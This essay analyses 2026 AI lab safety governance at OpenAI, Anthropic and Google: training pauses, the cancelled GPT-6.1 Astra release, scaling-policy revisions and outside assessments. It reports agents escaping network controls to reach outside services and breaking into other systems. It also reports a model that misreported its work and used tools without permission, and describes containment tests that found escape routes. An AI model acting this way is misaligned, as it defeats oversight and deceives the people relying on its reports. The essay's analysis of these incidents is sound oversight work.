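On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, the highest danger level in its policy, and needed stronger safeguards. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra that month. The framework allowed this once the safeguards were adequate, but the Critical classification delayed the release by weeks at most, unless OpenAI had privately planned a much earlier launch.

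The second pause followed a much smaller incident. On 20 September, during training, an agent found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

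Fifteen minutes is a large improvement on the spring and summer, when almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alarm that led to a full investigation. Staff responded more slowly, taking about two and a half hours to stop the task. In August OpenAI had said that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either this alert did not count as one of the most severe, or staff did not meet the new standard.

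Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days. If OpenAI had a three-month lead over a rival that kept working at full speed, 25 days would be more than a quarter of that lead. The actual loss could have been smaller, since the August pause covered only one stage of training. It could also have been larger, since the biggest run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

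Customers noticed much less. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the first week of the September pause. A training pause delays products due in several months, while finished models can go on sale as planned, so a company can accept it more easily than a ban on launches, at least at first.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

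On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

The model had become worse in two other ways, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release safely.

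News organisations described the decision differently. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of later models instead. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said only that the company had chosen not to release the model. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which fits Zeff's account better.

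GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case so far of test results stopping an OpenAI launch. After the GPT-4o update that flattered users, the company had promised to let a model's behaviour block a launch even when other measures looked good. Astra was more capable than the model it would have replaced, but OpenAI held it back because of how it behaved. The company's own researchers raised the objections before any customer had used the model, whereas outsiders had to expose the problems with Microsoft's Recall.

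It is less clear how much power the researchers had. They raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision to the public, but under the 2025 framework OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on safeguards. If the leadership agreed with the researchers, the case shows that it listened to them, but not what would have happened if Sam Altman had wanted to launch.

The decision also cost OpenAI less than cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have, because it had just released three new models and could keep selling them. The faults mattered commercially too, since businesses that let an agent work on their files don't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. OpenAI would have had less commercial reason to hold back a model that pleased every customer but helped a few people make weapons.

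Jain judged GPT-6.1 Astra partly by comparing it with its predecessor, which is a practical way to notice that something has gone wrong. But if every model only has to be about as honest as the last one, small declines, each within the margin of error, could add up to a large one. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they compared new damage with damage they had already accepted. OpenAI could guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed standard.

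### Disputes over safety staff

OpenAI denied a *Financial Times* account of a July reorganisation of its Preparedness team. A change of reporting line can matter even when nobody loses a job. Microsoft's security reviewers, for example, kept their role in 2014 but moved into a division with products to ship. The important questions for the Preparedness team are whether it still has enough computing power and access to finished models, and whether its leader can raise objections with someone who is not responsible for the launch date.

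David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in October, and the company replied to it. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers. Neither event by itself proves that safety work was losing influence, since people leave or lose jobs for many reasons. But staff who believe, rightly or wrongly, that colleagues lost their jobs for raising concerns will be slower to raise their own. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers spoke up, so it has a practical interest in explaining such dismissals clearly to its staff.

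### The November procedures

On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller description of how it controls a model from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from contained research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back the release if the evidence falls short.

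| Stage | Main protections | What changes at the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring | Staff can use the model in their ordinary work |
| Use by staff | Alignment training, classifiers and monitoring | The public gets access, including people who want to misuse the model |
| Public release | Alignment training, classifiers and investigation of suspicious users | |

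The first review addresses a gap in the older arrangements, which focused on public launches. A model that staff use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. This review is also the most likely to annoy the reviewers' colleagues, who have to wait for the new model.

OpenAI also built a central system for stopping research work. Once somebody gives the order, the models' output stops within 35 seconds, whether or not the researcher who wrote the program included a way to stop it. If the central system fails, output from the most advanced research models stops too. Work also stops automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Someone would then have to decide to restart a test, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff could let one continue by deciding that the problem was not serious enough to stop it.

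Deciding when to restart is the other weak point. In July the tests resumed two days after a major incident, before the leaders in charge understood it. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Those rules will help only if the person who approves a restart has heard from every team that saw something odd.

*Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, describes how the company continued to test its defences by having its strongest models look for ways out of the improved test environment. The weaknesses they found included new routes to the internet and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate, the same two problems that staff had seen in May. This is encouraging, because OpenAI can fix flaws found this way before an agent exploits them. It also suggests that sealing off a capable model is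 difficult even for a company that has made it a priority.

OpenAI wants to require safety cases before training as well as before launches. On 28 September, the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it wrote that it should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. They would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misbehaviour. By November it had introduced safety cases. A safety case requires a team to write down why it believes a run is safe, which gives reviewers something definite to challenge. But the people who write it usually want the run to go ahead, so its value depends on who reads it and whether they can stop the run.

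Any employee can now propose that OpenAI disclose an incident. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is a considerable change from before May 2024, when departing employees risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. But the decision still stays inside OpenAI, and under the 2025 framework the leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also says it will investigate every failure of a safeguard, even a harmless one.

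The group may examine decisions at any of the three stages, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Both bodies had these roles before the break-in. The new procedures give them more chances to intervene and better information, but not more independence.

### Did safety work need an accident to gain power?

The board committee had used its authority before July. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's nonprofit. He added that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review. So the committee was more than a formality, although it is impossible to say how far the delays set OpenAI back without knowing which models they affected and for how long.

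Most of the other evidence suggests that the accident prompted OpenAI's new safety measures. OpenAI had monitors before July but did not run them on its most dangerous tests. It had a plan for safety incidents, but staff did not bring the May and June warnings together. The long pauses, the offline training and the fast stopping system all came after the company had to admit that its models had broken into someone else's computers. Microsoft likewise halted feature work in 2002 after two damaging worms.

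The September decisions are the best evidence of a more lasting change at OpenAI. It stopped training after the 20 September incident without an outside company having to report it first, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model had not caused a public accident. But both decisions came within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure. OpenAI had also recently admitted that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the cancellation. Leaders who cared only about the company's reputation might have made the same decisions that week.

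Most plausibly, safety staff already had some real authority at OpenAI, and the accident made the leadership willing to accept much larger losses when the staff used it. The monitors and automatic stops may survive a loss of interest, because somebody would have to switch them off deliberately. The willingness to cancel a model is more fragile, since the same few executives have to make an expensive choice each time. Microsoft's product teams listened to its security staff for some years after the 2002 memo, until competition in cloud computing gave them stronger reasons not to. By early December 2026, OpenAI's new arrangements had existed for less than four months.

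## Anthropic: a safety policy with pre-agreed triggers, and its revision under competition

OpenAI accepted long delays for safety only after its models had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic had tried to decide before any accident when safety should delay its work. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it set pre-agreed triggers and promised to stop training if the safeguards were not ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and, less than nine months later, said it had crossed a threshold very similar to one the promise had covered.

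### The promise of 2023

Anthropic modelled the policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) set the protections needed for models with a given degree of danger. Anthropic (2023) placed its models at ASL-2, which called for ordinary good practice. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. Before training an ASL-3 model, the company had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the weights. It could release the model only after leading experts had attacked the safeguards and failed to get seriously dangerous help.

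If the protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming British government proposals, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

A company that tests only finished models may find that it has already built one it can't protect. Anthropic therefore planned to test during training, each time a model's *effective compute* had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in training methods. The company aimed to set its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 120 units, for example, the test would trigger at 20. A model that narrowly avoided triggering it at 19 units would get its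 next test at 76 and trigger it then, well before reaching 120.

Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. But it said in a footnote that danger from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning could lead to a race to the bottom.

After a year, the company reported four small lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. One round of tests had finished three days late, for example, and the tests in one area had not been designed to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic then doubled the maximum interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably. Both arguments are reasonable, but the company had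 also shown that it could change a rule it found hard to keep.

### From a biology test to a decision

The last version before the big revision, version 2.2, had a threshold for weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic set out these steps:

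| Step | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Staff asked whether the model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested | The Responsible Scaling Officer could order full tests anyway |
| Full tests | Testers used versions without safety training and tried to bring out everything the model could do, ideally within about a month | |
| Capability report | Staff tried to show that the model was safely below the threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
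| Safeguards report | If they could not, staff had to show that the ASL-3 protections worked | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Before launch | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, received the decision and the reports | |

The strongest part of this procedure was its burden of proof. If staff could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, the company had to act as if the model had crossed it, so an ambiguous test result led to more protection. Under OpenAI's framework, a high score instead leads to a discussion about whether the model has really crossed the threshold.

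The procedure was weaker on independence. The chief executive, who was also responsible for the company's revenue, made the decision jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the policy named no one to break a tie. Internal reviewers could criticise the reports, and staff could take complaints about the officer to the board. But the launch did not need approval from the board or the Trust, which only received the decision.

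If the safeguards were late, the two decision-makers could approve a temporary substitute that gave the same protection, such as blocking all answers on a dangerous subject. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, if it could not protect the weights, delete them. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until its security was ready.

### Claude Opus 4 and the insider exception

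The weapons threshold affected the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the model might help someone make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model under ASL-3.

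The company ran classifiers on users' requests and the model's answers, and paid outsiders to find ways around them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights filled two terabytes and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

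These safeguards used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. The trigger therefore led Anthropic to change a valuable product on evidence that the company could easily have interpreted in its own favour. But there is no sign that it delayed the launch, because Anthropic had expected the threshold to matter soon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started building the protections before Opus 4 needed them, even though its previous model did not require them.

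Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. The older wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. The standard therefore no longer required protection against an engineer who worked with the weights every day and decided to sell them.

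Anthropic called this a minor revision. Trusted insiders are hard to defend against, and the company said it would keep improving its protections. But it removed a difficult requirement just before that requirement would have taken effect, which makes the May 2025 decision a weaker test of the policy.

Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, found another missing promise. In 2023 Anthropic had said it would define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before it trained an ASL-3 model. By May 2025 it had some broad thresholds for the next level but not the detailed tests. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that the board had to approve any change after consulting the Trust. Anthropic had recorded its decision to drop this promise in the policy's change log that March, where few people outside the company would have noticed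 it.

### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The main changes were:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready | Restrict or withdraw the model, and pause training on equally capable ones | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better |
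| Help with novel weapons | ASL-4 protections expected, with details to follow | ASL-3 protections covering more uses. Stronger ones become advice to the whole industry |
| AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states | Security research, records of all important development work, alignment tests and published reports. Security against states becomes advice to the industry |
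| Careless rivals | Anthropic might lower its safeguards while lobbying for regulation | The board and the Trust must approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals add to the danger anyway |
| Reporting | Summaries when a model launches | A Risk Report every three to six months, which most staff can read in full |

Anthropic retained two promises to delay. The first applies if the company has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

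Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to ship is greatest and when the 2023 promise mattered most.

Anthropic also replaced some requirements with a public list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". It said it would try not to weaken goals just because it had failed to reach them. By April it had reached two of the goals, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

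### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

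Ambiguous results explain why the thresholds did not persuade governments or rivals to act, as Anthropic had hoped they would. They are a poor reason to drop the promise to pause, because the old policy already had a rule for them, and the company had followed it with Opus 4 at what it called reasonable cost.

The second reason was that governments were prioritising economic growth and competitiveness, and the United States had made little progress on federal AI safety rules. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

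The third reason is the most persuasive. If nobody could build the required safeguards, the old policy would have led to an indefinite pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

That argument depends on what would happen during the pause. A pause could make the world more dangerous if customers moved to a less careful company, but it could make the world safer if rivals depended partly on copying Anthropic's methods, or if a pause by a leading company made governments act. Anthropic did not provide figures for any of these effects. It also said that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was withdrawing the promise before the problem had occurred.

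Anthropic can fairly say that competition was already well known in 2023, and that it changed its mind after learning how slowly governments would act. But it had publicized the promise when it was easy to keep, and by February 2026 job candidates, customers and lawmakers had been able to take it into account for more than two years.

### Was the promise ever a constraint?

An unnamed safety researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely in February 2024 that voluntary policies would work only for a while, and that competitive pressure would take over as companies approached human-level AI. The history of Anthropic's policy fits that prediction fairly well.

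The promise did influence the company while it was manageable to keep. Anthropic said it had developed its classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and the weapons threshold gave the staff building them a deadline that other teams had to respect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. A policy can have these effects even if the company would never have carried out the threat that would hurt it most.

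There is no public case of the policy forcing Anthropic to pause training. This alone does not show that the promise was empty, because the policy could have prevented a pause by getting safeguards ready in time. The February revision is stronger evidence, because Anthropic changed requirements that it expected to be unable to meet. It followed the proper procedure, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed the change and the board approved it after consulting the Trust.

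So the policy guaranteed only that Anthropic would have to explain itself in public before it broke the promise. Having to give an embarrassing explanation can discourage a company from making small retreats. But the procedure had no waiting period, and version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so critics could not respond before the old promise lapsed. A delay of six or twelve months before the weaker rules applied would have given them time, much as a company can hold back a looser error budget until the next period.

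Version 3.0 improves on the old policy by being more candid about what Anthropic will do alone, which GovAI valued. But like OpenAI's clause about careless rivals, it lets each company's promise weaken when another's does.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed its most striking restriction of 2026 in April, soon after it had weakened the policy. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. In the meantime, the company gave up sales of the model to the general public.

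The policy's thresholds did not require the restriction. Version 2.2 had listed cyberattacks as a danger that needed further study, and version 3.0 had no threshold for them. The decision therefore shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to hold back a valuable model, at least for a while, but it is little evidence of whether a pre-agreed trigger could have made them do it. By June Anthropic was selling the newer Claude Fable 5 to everybody, with safeguards.

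Written rules matter even when a company has good leaders, because a discretionary decision gives the next executives nothing to follow. In version 3.1, also published in April, Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it, but it had always been free to do so, and all its rivals are too.

### A resignation and an eleven-month gap

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026, 15 days before the company published version 3.0. Sharma wrote in a public letter that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter did not describe a broken rule or an overruled decision, so it is weak evidence about the revision itself, though Sharma had worked on the safeguards that the policy was supposed to protect. Anthropic had promised not to use contracts to stop former staff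 from raising safety concerns, which makes their public statements and their silence somewhat easier to interpret than those of OpenAI's former staff before 2024.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a more concrete failure, a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It also raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

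Those classifiers were the main protection Anthropic had added when it released Opus 4. An eleven-month gap is long given that only about 15 months passed between that launch and the August report, but the danger depends on how much traffic went unchecked and whether anyone took advantage of it. The policy ensured that Anthropic built the safeguard, but not that anyone regularly checked whether it was still working everywhere. Microsoft had a similar problem with its forgotten signing key.

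Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failure. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical about the new reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company was revealing alarming information that it "did not have to disclose". Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause, but it also introduced the Risk Reports, which gave better evidence about how well the company was doing.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

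The most important test of the new reports concerned AI research. If AI makes that research much faster, dangerous abilities may appear before anyone has built safeguards. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's main systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold with two conditions. The company had to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI had to be a plausible cause.

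Anthropic said in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

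METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". It was right, since nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left readers thinking the threshold was further away than the company believed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

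An earlier disagreement came in May, when METR (2026) concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk.

METR had much better access for its November assessment. Its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, the equivalent of two and a half people full-time, and they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

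The range of plausible answers was wide:

| Way of measuring | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own combined index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same kind of data analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's early models scored below their real ability, which would make the later improvement look too large. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is less certain how much AI speeds up messier work.

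Readers could not check much of this, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company explained that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a valid safety reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor. But a company would also want to hide such information for commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

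METR's terms let it disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and describe some of what was missing. Those terms seem better than the ones for an October review of another part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, although the company made no redactions. They expected different terms in future.

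### What crossing the threshold set off

In early November Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, compared its findings with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

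The timing suggests that outside scrutiny influenced the statement, though Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion anyway. The share sale probably encouraged candour too, because investors can sue a company over misleading statements in such a filing.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Under version 3.0, it must carry out the security research, record-keeping and alignment tests it had listed in advance, some of which it had already begun. An outside reviewer must also examine any Risk Report that covers a model meeting the threshold if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The next report is due by mid-February 2027 if Anthropic keeps to its schedule.

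Version 2.2 had a nearly equivalent threshold, an observed or projected year in which AI made two years' worth of progress. Crossing it would have required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to stop training more capable models. The two thresholds measure progress differently, so a model could cross one without crossing the other. But they are similar enough to show that the promise Anthropic gave up in February would probably have been very burdensome by November.

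The threshold also did not require the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's leaders chose to delay even though their written policy no longer required it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the share sale

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could choose some of its directors. According to Obsolete, *TIME* had reported that the Trust would appoint three of the five directors by November 2024. In May 2025 the company's website still listed only four directors. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority in April 2026, after the board had approved version 3.0.

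A majority of the board can replace the chief executive, which gives the Trust more potential power than any safety committee inside the company. The Trust's direct role in safety decisions is much smaller. The board only has to consult it about changes to the policy. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. A Risk Report needs the Trust's explicit approval only when the company relies heavily on the argument about rivals.

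There seems to be no public case of the Trust blocking a launch or a change to the policy. It may have agreed with the decisions or settled its objections privately. OpenAI's directors also had formal power in November 2023, but they fired Sam Altman and had to reinstate him after staff and investors took his side.

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. On those figures, the new shareholders had bought about 5% of the company, too little to outvote the existing shareholders. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the listed company keeps that provision, the large early investors have far more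 say over the Trust's future than the people who bought shares in November.

The sale is more likely to affect safety work through financial pressure. Employees who own shares, including those who write the Risk Reports, can now see every day what a delay does to their savings. Fortune reported that month that Anthropic had also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. To pay for it, the company must keep growing quickly, mainly by releasing new models.

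In 2023 Anthropic promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause, but by May 2025 its policy no longer included that promise. The $81 billion would make a pause of a few months easier to survive, but the spending commitments would make a long one very hard. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its six-week delay, so investors do not yet seem to regard a short pause as a threat. They have not had to judge a pause with no end date, which the original policy could have required.

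## Google and Meta: launch review in companies with large consumer products

When the AI race began, Google and Meta already had billions of users each and could fund research from their advertising income. Both also employed people to review products before launch. Google's AI reviewers worked mostly under the company's own rules, while Meta reviewed its products for privacy under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

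### Google's review before ChatGPT

Google published a set of AI Principles in 2018 and created a central team, Responsible Innovation, to check projects against them. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes the process shortly before ChatGPT appeared. A team "can request" a review before a launch. The reviewers assessed how much harm the product might do, then approved it, approved it with conditions or turned it down. If the product might affect several parts of Google, the decision went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were senior executives from research, product and business.

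Two employees told Bloomberg that Google's reviews were almost entirely voluntary, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The exceptions included research papers, Google Cloud's products and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. For most other products, reviewers therefore acted as advisers, and a team that expected objections could often launch without consulting them.

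The advisers still had influence. LaMDA, Google's language model for conversation, went through eleven reviews, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*. The company kept its image generator, Imagen, from the public partly because it reproduced stereotypes about skin colour and gender. Google had also stopped Imagen and a similar model, Parti, from drawing people, even in internal tests. This disappointed staff who tried the models, especially since other companies' models could draw people. Partly in response, researchers generated 20,000 artificial faces, showed that a filter could recognise the realistic ones, and then narrowed the ban to cover only those.

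In 2020 Google had also judged a chatbot called Meena too risky to release. Holding it back did Google little harm while no rival had a popular chatbot.

### "Code red" and the launch of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing *The New York Times*, reported that they proposed a "green lane" to shorten the assessment of possible harms. Under the plan, teams would also review some of their own AI work, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

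Jen Gennai, who led Responsible Innovation, told her team that month what this might mean for the scores Google gave products for launch readiness. Products would still need 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. A company can sensibly treat some harms as more urgent than others, but Google was discussing a lower standard just when it wanted to launch something, much as a software team might lower its reliability target to get out of a release freeze.

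The council that made the final decisions was under pressure too. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told it at a meeting that the chief executive was pushing hard to release AI products, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. Gennai, who was there, later summarised his message for her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

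In February 2023, a Google employee wrote in an internal forum that Bard, the company's planned chatbot, was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. Staff who tried Bard said its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill somebody.

In March two members of Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's launch. According to people familiar with the process, Gennai removed that recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

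Gennai disputed this account. She told *The New York Times* that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it had made Bard a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

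Even on Gennai's account, the people who had examined Bard had no say in whether to release it. If she also removed their recommendation, the executives may not have known it existed. At Microsoft, a security adviser's written objection went to the executives making the decision. Google's reviewers may have been too pessimistic. Some colleagues thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots, and Google did restrict the launch.

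Former Google staff also described a drawback of the older, slower system. One said that before the code red, engineers found it so hard to use the company's most advanced models that they tried out ideas on other companies' models instead. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager for Google's chatbots, thought the pressure from OpenAI had some benefits.

### A new place for the reviewers

In late 2022, Google moved Responsible Innovation into its compliance office, calling this a "milestone moment" for central oversight. In January 2024, Gennai left her role as the team's leader and Google split up the team, according to a WIRED report excerpted by OODA Loop. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that about 90% of the staff went to Trust and Safety. Google said their work would continue in a stronger form.

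The team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Bard, but that count doesn't measure how much power the reviewers had.

In April 2024 Google also moved its responsible AI researchers to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google said in *Building for our AI future* that it wanted them closer to where it built the models. Microsoft had given a similar reason for moving its security staff in 2014. Google's move had the same drawback, since the researchers now worked for the organisation that wanted to finish the model.

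Google's review has since become more formal than an invitation to request advice. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and other reviewers examine the products built with those models.

The two kinds of review cover different risks. A model may be safe enough to answer questions but not to control a web browser, where a hostile page could trick it into sending money. Approving the model alone would not have covered that risk, so Google gave Chrome's browsing agent a second model that can veto its actions and required a person to confirm each payment.

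### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing system card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a system card, which Google calls a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises the company had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model launched. It was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google denied to Fortune that it had gone back on its commitments, and promised a fuller technical report once the Gemini 2.5 models were generally available. That report appeared in late June, about three months after people started using the model.

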